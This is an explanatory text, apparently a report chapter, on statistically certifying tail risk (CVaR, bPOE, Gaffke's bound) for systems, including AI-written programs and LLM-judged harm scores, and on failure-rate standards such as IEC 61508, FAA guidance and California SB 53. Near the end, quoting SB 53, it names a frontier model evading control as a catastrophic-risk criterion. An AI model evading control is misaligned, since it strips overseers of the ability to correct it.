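The result depends on how tight the bound on the mean is. With γ = 0 and all losses 0, Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.245b again at β = 0.05. Counting failures does far better, because a certificate that losses are above 0 with probability at most q converts to a CVaR bound of bq/β, which equals the floor. But this method treats every failure as a loss of b, so its bound becomes very loose once the sample contains mild failures.

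Gaffke proposed a bound in 2005 that also takes the sizes of the losses into account. To apply it to a mean loss, the tester proceeds as follows:

1. Add one artificial loss, equal to the ceiling, to the n losses in the sample.
2. Draw n + 1 random weights that add up to 1, with all such combinations equally likely, and compute the weighted average of the losses.
3. Repeat the draw many times, and report the value that the weighted average stays at or below in a fraction 1 − δ of the draws.

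The artificial loss stands for any losses the sample might have missed. Its weight averages 1/(n + 1), but it exceeds about 3/n in 5% of draws. If all the real losses are 0, the weighted average is b times this weight, and the reported value is bq. Dividing bq by β gives the floor.

Suppose 10,000 runs of system A include exactly 50 failures, each with a loss of 10. The true CVaR at 0.99 is 5. With γ = 0 and δ = 0.05, the four methods give the following bounds for three different ceilings:

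| Loss ceiling b | Gaffke | Failure count | Brown | Thomas and Learned-Miller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 35 | 630 | 460 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 30,000 | 630,000 | 450,000 | 1,000,000 |

With a ceiling of 1,000, the floor is 30 and Gaffke's bound is 35, so no other distribution-free method could do much better on harmless samples of this size. The bPOE certificates also loosen as the ceiling rises. At a threshold of 5, where the true bPOE is 0.01, setting a = 1/5 gives a bound of 0.013 if the ceiling is 10 and 0.07 if it is 1,000.

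The number of test runs needed depends heavily on the bound used. For a system that never fails, certifying a CVaR of at most 5 at level 0.99 with a ceiling of 1,000 takes about 60,000 runs with Gaffke's bound, 82 million with Brown's and 600 million with Thomas and Learned-Miller's.

### What is proved about Gaffke's bound

Gaffke could not prove that the bound was valid for every sample size, so it remained a conjecture for two decades and could not support a certificate. Vlassis and Thomas (July 2026) proved it for any number of independent nonnegative variables in *An Exact Distribution-Free Test for Means of Nonnegative Random Variables*. Losses that cannot exceed b meet the nonnegativity condition when each is measured by how far it falls below b.

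Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026) note in *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* that Gaffke's bound is the Clopper–Pearson bound when every loss is either 0 or b. They also prove that, for large samples, the width of Gaffke's interval matches that of the usual normal approximation, so the exact guarantee adds almost no width. In their simulations, Gaffke's interval was always the shortest of those they compared.

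It is still not the best possible. Ming and colleagues prove that some other valid intervals are never wider and sometimes narrower, although they expect little practical gain. Their result is compatible with *On the Order-Conditional Optimality of Gaffke's Bound* (2026), which proves that Gaffke's bound is at least as good as every valid bound that ranks the possible samples in the same order. An improved bound therefore has to rank some samples differently.

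If the runs have different expected losses, the theorem guarantees only that the bound is at least the smallest expected loss, not the average. A tester who plans 5,000 easy runs and 5,000 hard ones therefore cannot use it to bound the average over both. Drawing each run's conditions at random from real use avoids this problem, because every run then has the same expected loss before its conditions are known. The theorem also requires independent runs. Zhu and Duchi prove that a different extension of the Clopper–Pearson test is valid under some kinds of dependence.

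For losses that take only a few fixed values, such as 0, 1 and 100, *Exact, narrow and fast* (2026) gives a simpler method. The tester can add together the random weights of runs with the same loss, and so needs only the number of runs at each value.

### Bounds from the whole loss distribution

Fixing γ is efficient if the tester wants CVaR at only one level. Snell and colleagues' method covers every level at once because it replaces the unknown F with a lower bound G and computes CVaR from G. Taking G from the DKW band gives Thomas and Learned-Miller's bound, but other choices of G are much better in the tail.

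Snell and colleagues use the ranks of the losses. For a continuous distribution, the value of F at the i-th lowest loss has the same distribution as the i-th lowest of n uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. The tester can therefore work out how low F could plausibly be at each rank. The Berk–Jones method sets a lower limit at every rank, each with the same chance of being wrong, and chooses that chance so that all the limits hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. The lower bound G stays flat above the largest sampled loss until it jumps to 1 at the ceiling.

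Suppose each limit must hold with probability 0.999 for the whole set to hold with probability 0.95. After 10,000 zeros, G puts probability 0.0007 on the ceiling, and the CVaR bound at β = 0.05 is 0.014b, a little more than twice the floor. CVaR does not depend on the low ranks, so Snell and colleagues also propose a truncated version that drops the limits on those ranks and tightens the rest.

*Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2026) tests such methods on models that mark tumours in medical images, label objects in photographs or identify emotions in text. The loss is the share of correct answers that the model misses. A model can reduce this loss to 0 by marking everything, but its output would be useless. The aim is therefore to choose a setting that keeps CVaR below a target, but not far below it.

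The experiments used 200 losses to choose each setting and were each repeated 1,000 times. The target was a CVaR of at most 0.4 at level 0.8, to be met with probability 0.9.

| Method | Share of trials that met the target | Average gap between CVaR and target |
|---|---|---|
| Order statistics | 1.00 | 0.34–0.37 |
| Truncated Berk–Jones | 1.00 | 0.32–0.34 |
| Occupancy-based | 0.93–0.96 | 0.08–0.14 |
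| Asymptotic method | 0.84 | not reported |

The first two methods are valid but wasteful. A gap of 0.32 means the worst fifth of losses averaged about 0.08 when 0.4 would have been acceptable. For photographs, the truncated Berk–Jones method needed 6.8 labels per image, compared with 3.3 for the occupancy-based method.

The asymptotic method is justified only in the limit of an infinitely large sample. With 200 losses, it missed the target in about 16% of trials, more than the permitted 10%. A tester who relied on it would report a δ smaller than the true error rate.

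The occupancy-based method sorts the 200 losses, which divide the range up to the ceiling into 201 bins. For continuous losses, every allocation of a batch of future losses among the bins is equally likely. The method raises each future loss to the top of its bin, computes CVaR for every possible allocation, and reports the value that a fraction 1 − δ of these CVaRs do not exceed. For large samples, it draws allocations at random instead of listing them all.

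The guarantee covers the CVaR of a finite batch, here 500 future losses, not the true CVaR of the system. The proof is also subtler than the description suggests, because the distributions are equally likely only before the tester has seen the 200 losses. The method becomes Gaffke's bound when applied to the mean loss in an unlimited batch, and that case shows how hard such a guarantee can be to prove. Shi and colleagues state the guarantee as a theorem for all quantile-based measures, and the coverage in their experiments is consistent with it.

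### Why sample estimates tend to be too low

The average of the worst share β of a sample cannot replace a certificate, because it underestimates the true CVaR on average. To compute it with the minimisation formula, the tester chooses γ to minimise γ plus 1/β times the sample's average excess over γ. For any fixed γ, that expression is correct on average. But the tester chooses the minimising γ separately for each sample, and the average of these minimums cannot exceed the minimum of the averages, which is the true CVaR.

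For system A at level 0.99, the estimate from 100 runs is the largest loss. It is 10 if at least one run fails, which has probability 39%, and 0 otherwise. The estimate therefore averages 3.9, although the true value is 5. With 1,000 runs it averages 4.98, so the bias soon becomes negligible for a system that fails this often.

Correcting the bias would not make the estimate a certificate, because an estimate can be right on average and still be too low in nearly every sample, as can happen with importance sampling.

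Estimates of bPOE have the same bias, because their formula also takes a minimum. Another defect is that the estimate is 0 whenever no loss in the sample reaches the threshold x, however many runs the tester made. This happens because a large enough a makes the score (a(X − x) + 1)⁺ equal 0 for every loss in the sample. By contrast, a certificate from 10,000 runs with no losses, a threshold of 5 and a ceiling of 10 would be 0.0006.

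### Assumptions that replace a ceiling

When a loss has no obvious upper bound, the tester may prefer to make an assumption about how quickly large losses become improbable. *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2020) derives error bounds for the usual estimate when the tail is light, for example when it falls at least as fast as a normal distribution's. For heavy tails, it assumes a bound on a moment of the loss, such as the average squared loss, and truncates large losses before averaging.

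We can find the cost of a moment limit by repeating the argument from n zeros. Suppose the tester knows that the average squared loss is at most M. A hidden loss of size L with probability p must then satisfy pL² ≤ M, so L can be as large as √(M/p). Its contribution to CVaR is pL/β, or √(Mp)/β. Since p can be anything up to q, a valid bound after n zeros is at least

√(Mq)/β, provided that q is at most β.

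This floor falls as 1/√n, whereas the floor for losses with a ceiling falls as 1/n. With M = 0.5, the average squared loss of system A, the bound at level 0.99 is still at least 1.2 after 10,000 harmless runs.

Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, study weaker assumptions, in which only the average of X^(1+λ) has a limit M, for some λ between 0 and 1. They find that the estimation error shrinks at the rate

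(1/β) · M^(1/(1+λ)) · (ln(1/δ)/n)^(λ/(1+λ)),

apart from a constant, and that no method can achieve a faster rate. Extending the argument from n zeros to this assumption gives the same expression. If λ is 0.5, reducing the error by half takes eight times as many runs, and the number rises without limit as λ approaches 0.

*Gaussian-efficient nonasymptotic confidence sets for unbounded means* (2026) extends Gaffke's method to unbounded observations. Any such extension needs another restriction on the tail to provide an upper bound, by the Bahadur–Savage result.

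A limit on a moment is no easier to verify from the sample than a ceiling. The rare fault from the monitoring example, which causes a loss of one million, adds ten million to the average squared loss, but a sample of 1,000 runs will almost certainly miss it. A tester who estimated M from a sample without the fault would get a value near 0.5 for system A, even though the system has the fault. A ceiling is often easier to defend because it may follow from a physical limit or an insurance contract, whereas a moment limit requires knowing how probable the rare losses are.

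### Outliers and subadditivity

One extreme value can greatly change an estimated CVaR. In 1,000 runs at level 0.99, the estimate is the average of the ten largest losses, so a single recorded loss of one million raises it by about 100,000. The estimated VaR at 0.99 barely changes, however large that loss is. Kou, He and their colleagues wanted regulators to value this robustness above subadditivity, and a short proof shows why a measure cannot have both.

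Suppose a system has n equally likely conditions and loses xᵢ in condition i. Let ρ be a measure that depends only on the loss distribution, is subadditive and translation invariant, and is 0 for a system without losses. Then ρ is at least the average loss. To prove this, consider n copies of the system, with the losses of copy k shifted cyclically by k conditions. All the copies have the same loss distribution, and so the same ρ. Their losses add up to x₁ + … + xₙ in every condition, so ρ of the sum equals this total. By subadditivity, the total is at most n times ρ of one copy, and dividing by n gives the bound.

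If one of n non-negative losses grows without limit, so does their average, and ρ must grow with it. A single extreme record, however small its share of the sample, can therefore make CVaR, or any other coherent measure that depends only on the distribution, arbitrarily large.

VaR's insensitivity to the size of an extreme loss is helpful if the loss comes from a misplaced decimal point, but it can be a defect if the loss really occurred, because that loss may be the most important result of the test.

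Mulumudi and colleagues propose a CVaR estimate that tolerates some corrupted records. It caps every excess at a fixed level, divides the sample into blocks and takes the median of the block averages, so corrupted records in a minority of blocks have little effect. But a genuine disaster also affects only one or two blocks, so it has little effect on the median either. The method is therefore reliable only if the assumed moment limit rules out disasters large enough to matter.

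Mulumudi and colleagues show that with heavy-tailed losses, a single observation can also change which system has the lowest estimated CVaR, even if the true values are well separated. The probability of this shrinks as the sample size n grows, but only as a power of n.

For a safety certificate, records that are too low are more dangerous than records that are too high. Suppose a tester knows that at most a share η of the records are wrong, but not which ones or by how much. Replacing ε with ε + η in Thomas and Learned-Miller's formula restores a valid bound. At β = 0.01, an η of 0.001 can add as much as 0.1b to the bound, so a few unreliable records in a thousand can add more than all the sampling error in Gaffke's bound.

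### Ceilings for programs written by a language model

In *Robustness Starts with the Objective*, Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026) had to supply ceilings when they certified programs written by Claude Opus 5. The programs manage computer systems, for example by deciding which requests a busy processor should accept. Each is a candidate to replace an existing program, and the loss is the candidate's cost minus the existing program's cost on the same workload, so a negative loss is an improvement.

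If CVaR at 0.95 is negative, the new program has a lower average cost than the old one even over the 5% of workloads where it compares worst. Its mean cost over all workloads is then lower too, because the mean never exceeds CVaR. CVaR is also subadditive, so the average of the worst 5% of gaps from the best possible cost is smaller for the new program than for the old one. Karimi and colleagues can certify this without computing the best possible cost, which would often take too long.

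They used about 28,000 fresh workloads per problem, δ = 0.01 and the DKW bound, with a ceiling M on how much worse the new program could be. These numbers make ε about 0.009, so the bound is

0.82 · (the average of the worst 4.1% of sampled losses) + 0.18 · M.

For a certificate, the bound has to be negative. The average improvement over the worst 4.1% of workloads must therefore be more than M/4.5.

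Karimi and colleagues derived M by hand from each program and the limits on its workloads. Some programs compute a solution, compare it with the old program's and return the better one. They can never do worse than the old program, so M is 0. Two server-placement programs make no such comparison. Their workloads have at most 70 sites in a square with sides of 1,000. At least three sites receive a server, and each remaining site adds at most 2,000 to the cost, so M is 67 × 2,000 = 134,000. The resulting CVaR bounds were as high as 372% of the old program's mean cost, although all five server-placement programs had a negative CVaR in the sample.

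A better statistical method would not have helped those two programs. Gaffke's bound would reduce the weight on M from 0.18 to little more than 0.003, the minimum for this sample size. But M is so large that it would still add nearly 7% of the old program's mean cost, while the average improvement in the sample was only 0.57%. The developers would do better to add the comparison, which reduces M to 0.

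Programs that assign requests as they arrive cannot use this remedy, because they cannot undo earlier decisions. In one such problem, matching pairs of items, two programs could do worse only in the first group of arrivals and had an M of 4. The other three could lose something in every group and had an M of about 330. Two of the five received certificates. The ceiling adds far less here than in the server problem, so a tighter bound on the mean might have been enough to certify the rest.

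Of the 35 programs, 24 received certificates. Five of the 35 belong to one problem with a finite list of workloads. Karimi and colleagues ran every workload on the list, so they could compute CVaR exactly and needed neither M nor δ. The 99% confidence applies separately to each of the other 30 programs, so the expected number of false certificates is at most 0.3.

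## How the choice of loss scale changes each guarantee

The tester must also choose a scale for the losses. Taking base-10 logarithms turns a loss of 100 into 2 without changing the system or the order of its outcomes. The exceedance probability stays the same if the threshold is also converted, and the new VaR is the logarithm of the old one. CVaR and bPOE generally don't convert this way, so two testers who use different scales can disagree about which system is safer, even with the same records.

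### What happens when the scale changes

Let g be a continuous, strictly increasing function that turns each loss X into a new loss g(X). Then g(X) is above g(x) exactly when X is above x, so

P(g(X) > g(x)) = P(X > x).

The exceedance probability stays the same, provided that the threshold moves with the loss. By the equivalence between the exceedance probability and VaR, it follows that

VaR_α(g(X)) = g(VaR_α(X)).

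Certificates convert between loss scales in the same way. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the corresponding rule for samples: transforming every loss and then taking the r-th highest gives the same result as transforming only the r-th highest loss. An analyst who reports the highest of 59 temperatures can therefore convert it to another scale afterwards without extra runs.

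VaR also follows every continuous change of scale that never reverses the order of two losses, even if it merges some losses into one value. Fadina, Liu and Wang (2022) prove in *One axiom to rule them all* that, among measures that depend only on the loss distribution, only quantiles follow every such change, counting the largest possible loss as the quantile at level 1. *Quantiles and Medians* reaches a similar result for measures that never fall when the exceedance probabilities rise. Such a measure must be a quantile if it follows just the increasing concave changes, which compress large losses as the logarithm does.

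If the unit or origin of the loss scale changes, so that each loss x becomes g(x) = hx + a with h positive, the new CVaR is g of the old one, because CVaR is positively homogeneous and translation invariant. No other strictly increasing g has this property for all loss distributions. Suppose that a fraction p of the worst share β has loss v, the rest of that share has a smaller loss u, and no other loss is above u. CVaR is then pv + (1 − p)u on the old scale and pg(v) + (1 − p)g(u) on the new one. The second equals g of the first for every u, v and p only if g is a straight line. Bellini and Liebrich give the same result for the mean, which is CVaR with β = 1.

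Liu, Cui and Pang (2020) point out in *Solving Nonsmooth Nonconvex Compound Stochastic Programs with Applications to Risk Measure Minimization* that bPOE stays the same when the same increasing linear function is applied to the loss and the threshold. This does not hold for any wider class of functions. If bPOE stayed the same at every threshold, its inverse, CVaR, would have to be transformed by the same function, which is true in general only for linear functions.

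### A ranking that reverses

Let system C now lose 10 with probability 0.01 and otherwise 1, and let system D lose 100 with probability 0.001 and otherwise 1.

| | C | D | Lower figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaR at 0.99 | 1 | 1 | equal |
| CVaR at 0.99 | 10 | 10.9 | C |
| CVaR at 0.99, base-10 logarithms | 1 | 0.2 | D |
| bPOE at a threshold of 5 | 0.0225 | 0.0248 | C |
| bPOE at the same threshold, logarithms | 0.0143 | 0.0029 | D |
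| P(X > 5) | 0.01 | 0.001 | D |
| P(X > 50) | 0 | 0.001 | C |

In D's worst 1%, a tenth of the losses are 100 and the rest are 1, so the average is 10 + 0.9 = 10.9. The logarithms of those losses are 2 and 0, and their weighted average is 0.2. In C's worst 1%, every loss is 10, which has a logarithm of 1.

A much smaller change of scale also reverses the ranking. Raising every loss to the power 0.95 gives a CVaR of 8.91 for C and 8.84 for D. Since D's failures are ten times rarer, D has the higher CVaR only if the step from 1 to 100 is more than ten times as large as the step from 1 to 10. The step to 100 is 11 times as large on the original scale and twice as large on the logarithmic one. Test data cannot settle which scale is right, because that depends on how bad the outcomes are rather than how often they happen.

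A CVaR bound can be converted from the original scale to a concave scale g, but not back, because the average of the g values is at most g of the average. A bound of 10.9 on D's CVaR therefore gives a valid bound of log 10.9, or 1.04, on the logarithmic scale. Converting the logarithmic CVaR of 0.2 back gives 1.6, far below the true CVaR of 10.9. However, 1.6 is still a valid bound on D's VaR, because VaR never exceeds CVaR on the logarithmic scale and converting a VaR back gives the VaR in the original units. The logarithmic certificate guarantees that losses above 1.6 occur in at most 1% of uses, but it does not bound their average size in the original units.

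The effect is largest for heavy tails. By the formulas of Norton and colleagues, taking the logarithm of a Pareto loss with k = 1.1 reduces the ratio of bPOE to exceedance probability from 14 to 2.7, because the logarithm has an exponential distribution. *Probability equivalent level of Value at Risk and higher-order Expected Shortfalls* (2022) proves more generally that, for continuous losses with a finite mean, a concave increasing change of scale never raises this ratio. For a Pareto loss with k = 1 and a minimum of 1, CVaR is infinite, but the CVaR of its natural logarithm at level 0.99 is 5.6.

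### Severity grades

A tail average is informative about harm only if differences on the loss scale are meaningful. They are meaningful for repair bills in dollars, for example, because the operator pays the sum of the bills. The average bill is therefore a real cost, and there is no reason to take logarithms first.

*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies a standard classification of scales to AI. On an ordinal scale only the order matters, so any increasing relabelling is allowed. On an interval scale differences also matter, so only changes of unit and origin are allowed. The exceedance probability and VaR therefore make sense for ordinal severity grades, while CVaR and bPOE require at least an interval scale.

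Suppose an authority grades the three outcomes of C and D as minor (1), serious (2) and catastrophic (3). CVaR at 0.99 is 2 for C and 1.2 for D. If the authority assigns 12 to the catastrophic grade instead, D's CVaR becomes 2.1 and the ranking reverses, even though the grades keep the same order. The rate of serious or worse outcomes is 0.01 for C and 0.001 for D under either numbering.

### Scores from a model acting as judge

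Developers often ask a language model to grade another model's responses, for example from 1 to 10. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that treating ordinal grades as interval data produces systematic inversions in estimated effects, which more data cannot correct. It recommends a Rasch model, which places the responses on an underlying scale, estimates the boundaries between grades instead of assuming they are evenly spaced, and accounts for differences in how strict the judges are.

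*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a related model and shows that one can stretch or shift its scale without changing the model. CVaR stretches and shifts with the scale, so a ranking by CVaR on the fitted scale does not depend on the choice of unit or origin. But the fitted scale describes how judges assign grades, and equal steps on it are not necessarily equal amounts of harm. A tester who averages values on this scale still has to argue that equal steps represent equal harm.

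*Rating the Raters* (2026) compares a hate-speech scale built from human ratings with one built from language models' ratings. The two scales put comments in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.916, but they place some items differently. Even a perfect rank correlation would not show that the two scales give the same CVaR ranking, because an increasing change of scale can alter a CVaR ranking but leaves the rank correlation the same.

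Failure rates based on judges' scores have a different weakness, because the scores can be inconsistent and crowded together. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) collected ten ratings of each response from each of 12 judge models. At least one rating in five differed from the judge's most common rating for that response. The scores were also crowded near the top of the scale, with preferred responses often scoring above 8 out of 10 and rejected ones only slightly lower. If the failure line lies in the crowded region, small changes in the judge's scoring can move many responses across it. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) recommends reporting the whole distribution of scores and the share that crosses each of several thresholds.

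A judge's scale is nevertheless easier to correct for a failure rate than for CVaR. If the judge ranks responses correctly, the tester only has to find the score that corresponds to the agreed failure threshold, by comparing human and model verdicts on cases near that threshold. For CVaR, people would have to say how much worse each outcome is than the others throughout the tail, where examples are rarest.

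### Money set against lives

Combining different kinds of harm requires an exchange rate. Suppose one system causes $10 million of damage with probability 0.01, another kills one person with probability 0.001, and neither causes any other loss. If a death counts as v dollars, the CVaRs at 0.99 are $10 million and v/10, so the second system looks worse only if v is above $100 million. People who agree that a death is worse than $10 million of damage may still disagree about whether it is worse than $100 million of damage.

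Changing v alters the losses from deaths but not those from damage, so it is not a change of unit. If a failure means any death or any damage above $1 million, the failure rates are 0.01 and 0.001 for every v. A tester can also avoid choosing v by certifying the CVaR of damage and the CVaR of deaths separately, but somebody must then set a limit for each.

### SHARP

Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) apply CVaR to judges' scores in *SHARP*, a comparison of 11 language models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three judge models assess each response for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information. The method converts their 1-to-10 grades into evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1, and combines the assessments into a harm score h for each of the four dimensions. The "log-risk" is the sum of −ln(1 − h + 0.000001) over the four dimensions, and the main measure is its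 CVaR at level 0.95.

Abhishek and colleagues prefer log-risk to a combined "any-harm" score H, which lies between 0 and 1, because most models' CVaRs on H are above 0.96. Apart from a small constant, log-risk is −ln(1 − H), so it increases by 2.3 both when H rises from 0 to 0.9 and when H rises from 0.99 to 0.999.

| CVaR at 0.95 | Any-harm score | Log-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (lowest) | 0.772 | 1.689 |
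| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.971 | 3.868 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.967 | 3.895 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (highest) | 0.998 | 8.397 |

The highest CVaR is 1.3 times the lowest on one scale and five times the lowest on the other. Abhishek and colleagues describe such gaps in log-risk as severalfold increases in worst-case harm. But they also call both scores ordinal, and ratios of ordinal scores have no meaning.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B swap ranks between the two scales. This is weak evidence of a real reversal, because the 95% interval for their difference in log-risk, −0.886 to 0.645, includes zero. No other pair changes order in the reported figures, so in this study the choice of scale affected the size of the gaps between models far more than their ranking.

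The ranking also changed little when Abhishek and colleagues removed a judge, altered the formula for combining judges or moved the tail level. But all these checks keep the grades evenly spaced, so they do not test that assumption. Abhishek and colleagues acknowledge that the weights in their bias score are a normative judgement, which other stakeholders could make differently.

### Capping the loss

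The constant 0.000001 in the log-risk formula prevents an infinite logarithm, but it also caps the loss at about 13.8 for each dimension and 55 in total. If a tester had drawn the 901 prompts at random from real use and wanted a distribution-free certificate with δ = 0.05, the bound on CVaR at 0.95 would have to be at least 3.7 even if every response were harmless. That is above the measured values for the two best models. A constant of one in a billion would raise the minimum to 5.5, so the choice of constant can decide whether a model passes even though it hardly affects ordinary scores.

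A tester whose losses have no ceiling can impose one by replacing X with min(X, K), the loss capped at K. The capped loss never exceeds K, so a finite CVaR certificate is always possible. It covers only the capped loss, however. Take system A with the rare fault that costs one million, which has a true CVaR of 1,005 at level 0.99, and suppose that 10,000 runs include 50 ordinary failures but miss the fault. Gaffke's method then gives these bounds at δ = 0.05:

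| Cap K | True CVaR of the capped loss | Certified bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.01 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 35 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,005 | 30,000 |

All three certificates are true, but anyone who reads the second as a bound on the actual loss will understate CVaR by a factor of nearly 30. Raising the cap to a million includes the fault but makes the bound too loose to be useful.

The capped certificate omits at most E[(X − K)⁺]/β, the expected excess over the cap divided by the tail mass. With a cap of 1,000, this is 999. The tester needs outside evidence to bound it, since the sample contains no loss above the cap. If an insurer pays everything above K, the capped loss is the operator's real loss, so the certificate covers the operator's risk but not that of the insurer or anyone harmed by the system. The cap does not change exceedance probabilities at thresholds below K, or VaR if VaR is below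 K.

### Is a threshold any less of a value judgement?

Choosing a threshold is also a value judgement. D has the lower failure rate at a threshold of 5 and C has the lower rate at 50, so whoever chooses the threshold can decide which system looks safer. The exceedance probability is an average on a scale that counts every loss up to the threshold as 0 and every loss above it as 1. Few people would accept that scale as a description of harm.

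A threshold requires less agreement than a graded scale. People who disagree about how much worse a catastrophic outcome is than a serious one may still agree that both are failures. A threshold is easiest to defend when something changes at that point, such as a component melting. If outcomes get steadily worse without such a change, the choice of threshold can be as arbitrary as the spacing of severity grades.

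For some pairs of systems, neither choice matters. If one system's exceedance probability is no higher than the other's at every threshold, its VaR is no higher at every level. Its CVaR is also no higher on any increasing scale, because CVaR is an average of VaRs. A tester can check this by comparing the two exceedance curves. The curves of C and D cross at 10, so the choice matters for them.

Bignozzi and colleagues propose separate limits at several thresholds, which can settle such a case without assigning a numerical loss to each outcome. A rule that allows losses above 1 in at most 2% of uses and losses above 10 in at most 0.05% accepts C and rejects D. Whoever sets the limits must justify both percentages, but doesn't have to decide how many serious failures are as bad as one catastrophe.

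## Safety requirements stated as failure rates

Regulations often limit the probability of failure, as Royset (2018) notes in *Good and Bad Uncertainty*, a talk on engineering design. Such a limit combines a threshold x, which defines failure, with the highest acceptable rate p. The rate also needs a unit, such as per use, per hour or per year, because the figures for the same system can differ by many orders of magnitude between units.

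### Industrial safety functions

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that keep equipment safe, such as a control that shuts down a boiler when the pressure rises too high. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a range of permitted rates of dangerous failure. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* reproduces them from the 2010 edition:

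| Level | Failures per demand | Failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The lower end of the SIL 4 range is also the lowest rate that anyone may claim under the standard.

The automation company Omron explains how to find the required safety integrity level (SIL) in *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* For a function that operates rarely, the designer divides the tolerable accident rate by the rate of demands to get the largest share of demands on which the function may fail. Suppose a boiler's pressure rises dangerously once in ten years, and the owner tolerates one explosion in 20,000 years. The shutdown control may fail on at most 0.00005/0.1 = 0.0005 of demands, which puts it in SIL 3. For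 a function that operates continuously, the permitted failure rate per hour is the tolerable accident rate per hour.

The per-demand limits apply to functions that operate no more than once a year, according to the 2005 wording that Omron quotes. The limits in the two columns differ by a factor of 10,000, which is close to the number of hours in a year (8,760), so they are nearly equivalent for a function with one demand a year.

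The standard defines the per-demand figure as the average share of time during which the function is unavailable, which is not quite an exceedance probability. If a valve sticks unnoticed at a rate of one in a million per hour and engineers test it once a year, the probability that it is stuck rises from 0 just after a test to about 0.9% just before the next, with an average of 0.44%. This average equals the failure rate per demand only if demands are equally likely throughout the year.

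The definition fits software even less well, because software can be available and still respond wrongly. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation* argues that a program that restarts instantly after each failure is always available, so its figure is 0 no matter how often it fails. But under a note in the standard, failures that the demand itself causes also count. A requirement for software should therefore state that a wrong response is a failure.

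*IEC 61508 Modes of Operation* also explains why software failures have a probability even though the same input always produces the same failure. The inputs arrive at random, so the failures do too. If failures occur at a constant rate, that rate is the standard's per-hour figure.

### Aircraft systems

The US aviation regulator's guidance, FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), sets a different limit for each severity of failure:

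| Severity | Typical effect | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | about 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | about 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | about 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ or less |

The limit of one in a billion applies to each failure condition, such as the loss of a particular function, not to the whole aircraft. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives it from an overall target of less than one accident in 10 million hours from all systems together. If a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate. The 100 rates then add up to at most 10⁻⁷ per hour, whether or not the failures are independent.

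According to MathPages' *Probability for Regulatory Requirements*, "average probability per flight hour" is the probability of the failure condition on a flight, averaged over the aircraft's life and divided by the average flight length. A condition with a probability of five in a billion per flight just meets the catastrophic limit if flights last five hours on average, but exceeds it by a factor of five if they last one hour. The average can hide large differences between flights. If one flight in a thousand carries nearly all the risk, that flight is almost a thousand times as dangerous as the average.

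The guidance is less exact than a statistical certificate. The FAA counts a rate of up to three times the catastrophic limit as "on the order of" that limit, so a calculated rate of three in a billion can be acceptable. A tester who wants to certify compliance has to know whether to set p to one in a billion or three in a billion, because the lower figure takes three times as many test hours.

Besides meeting the required failure rate, an aircraft must be designed so that no single failure can cause a catastrophic condition. No bound on the loss distribution can show that an aircraft complies with this rule, because the rule concerns the design. The FAA also generally considers a numerical analysis insufficient by itself because its assumptions are uncertain.

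### Frequency and severity together

The FAA's limits fall by a factor of 100 with each step in severity, so they resemble limits on an exceedance curve. But to get the curve for a whole aircraft, an analyst has to add the rates of all failure conditions at or above each severity.

For accidents that can kill many people, analysts often use an F–N curve, an exceedance curve that shows the yearly frequency F of accidents with N or more deaths. A regulator can draw a limit line and require the curve to stay below it. If the line is F = 0.001/N², accidents with 10 or more deaths may happen at most once in 100,000 years on average, and those with 100 or more at most once in 10 million years.

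A limit line can also bound the average number of deaths. An accident that kills k people counts toward F(N) for every N from 1 to k, so the expected number of deaths per year is F(1) + F(2) + F(3) + … Under the line 0.001/N², this sum is at most 0.0016. Under the less steep line 0.001/N, the sum is bounded only if the number of people at risk is bounded. With 1,000 people at risk, the bound is 0.0075 deaths a year.

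To certify compliance with a limit line, a tester can either bound the whole curve or certify a few points on it, dividing δ among them. Because the curve never rises, an upper bound certified at one value of N also holds at larger values, and it shows compliance until the limit line falls below the certified rate.

### AI laws with a severity but no probability

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, sets a severity threshold for AI accidents but no acceptable rate. *California SB 53* (2025), as held by the policy archive AGORA, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack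 or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.

"More than 50" matches the strict inequality in P(X > 50). The thresholds for people and property can form a single definition of failure without an exchange rate between lives and money. The missing parts are p and the unit of exposure. The law requires large developers to describe how they define and assess their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and these thresholds can differ between companies.

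SB 53 was still in force as of November 2026. No California law sets a substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier AI. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as focused on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

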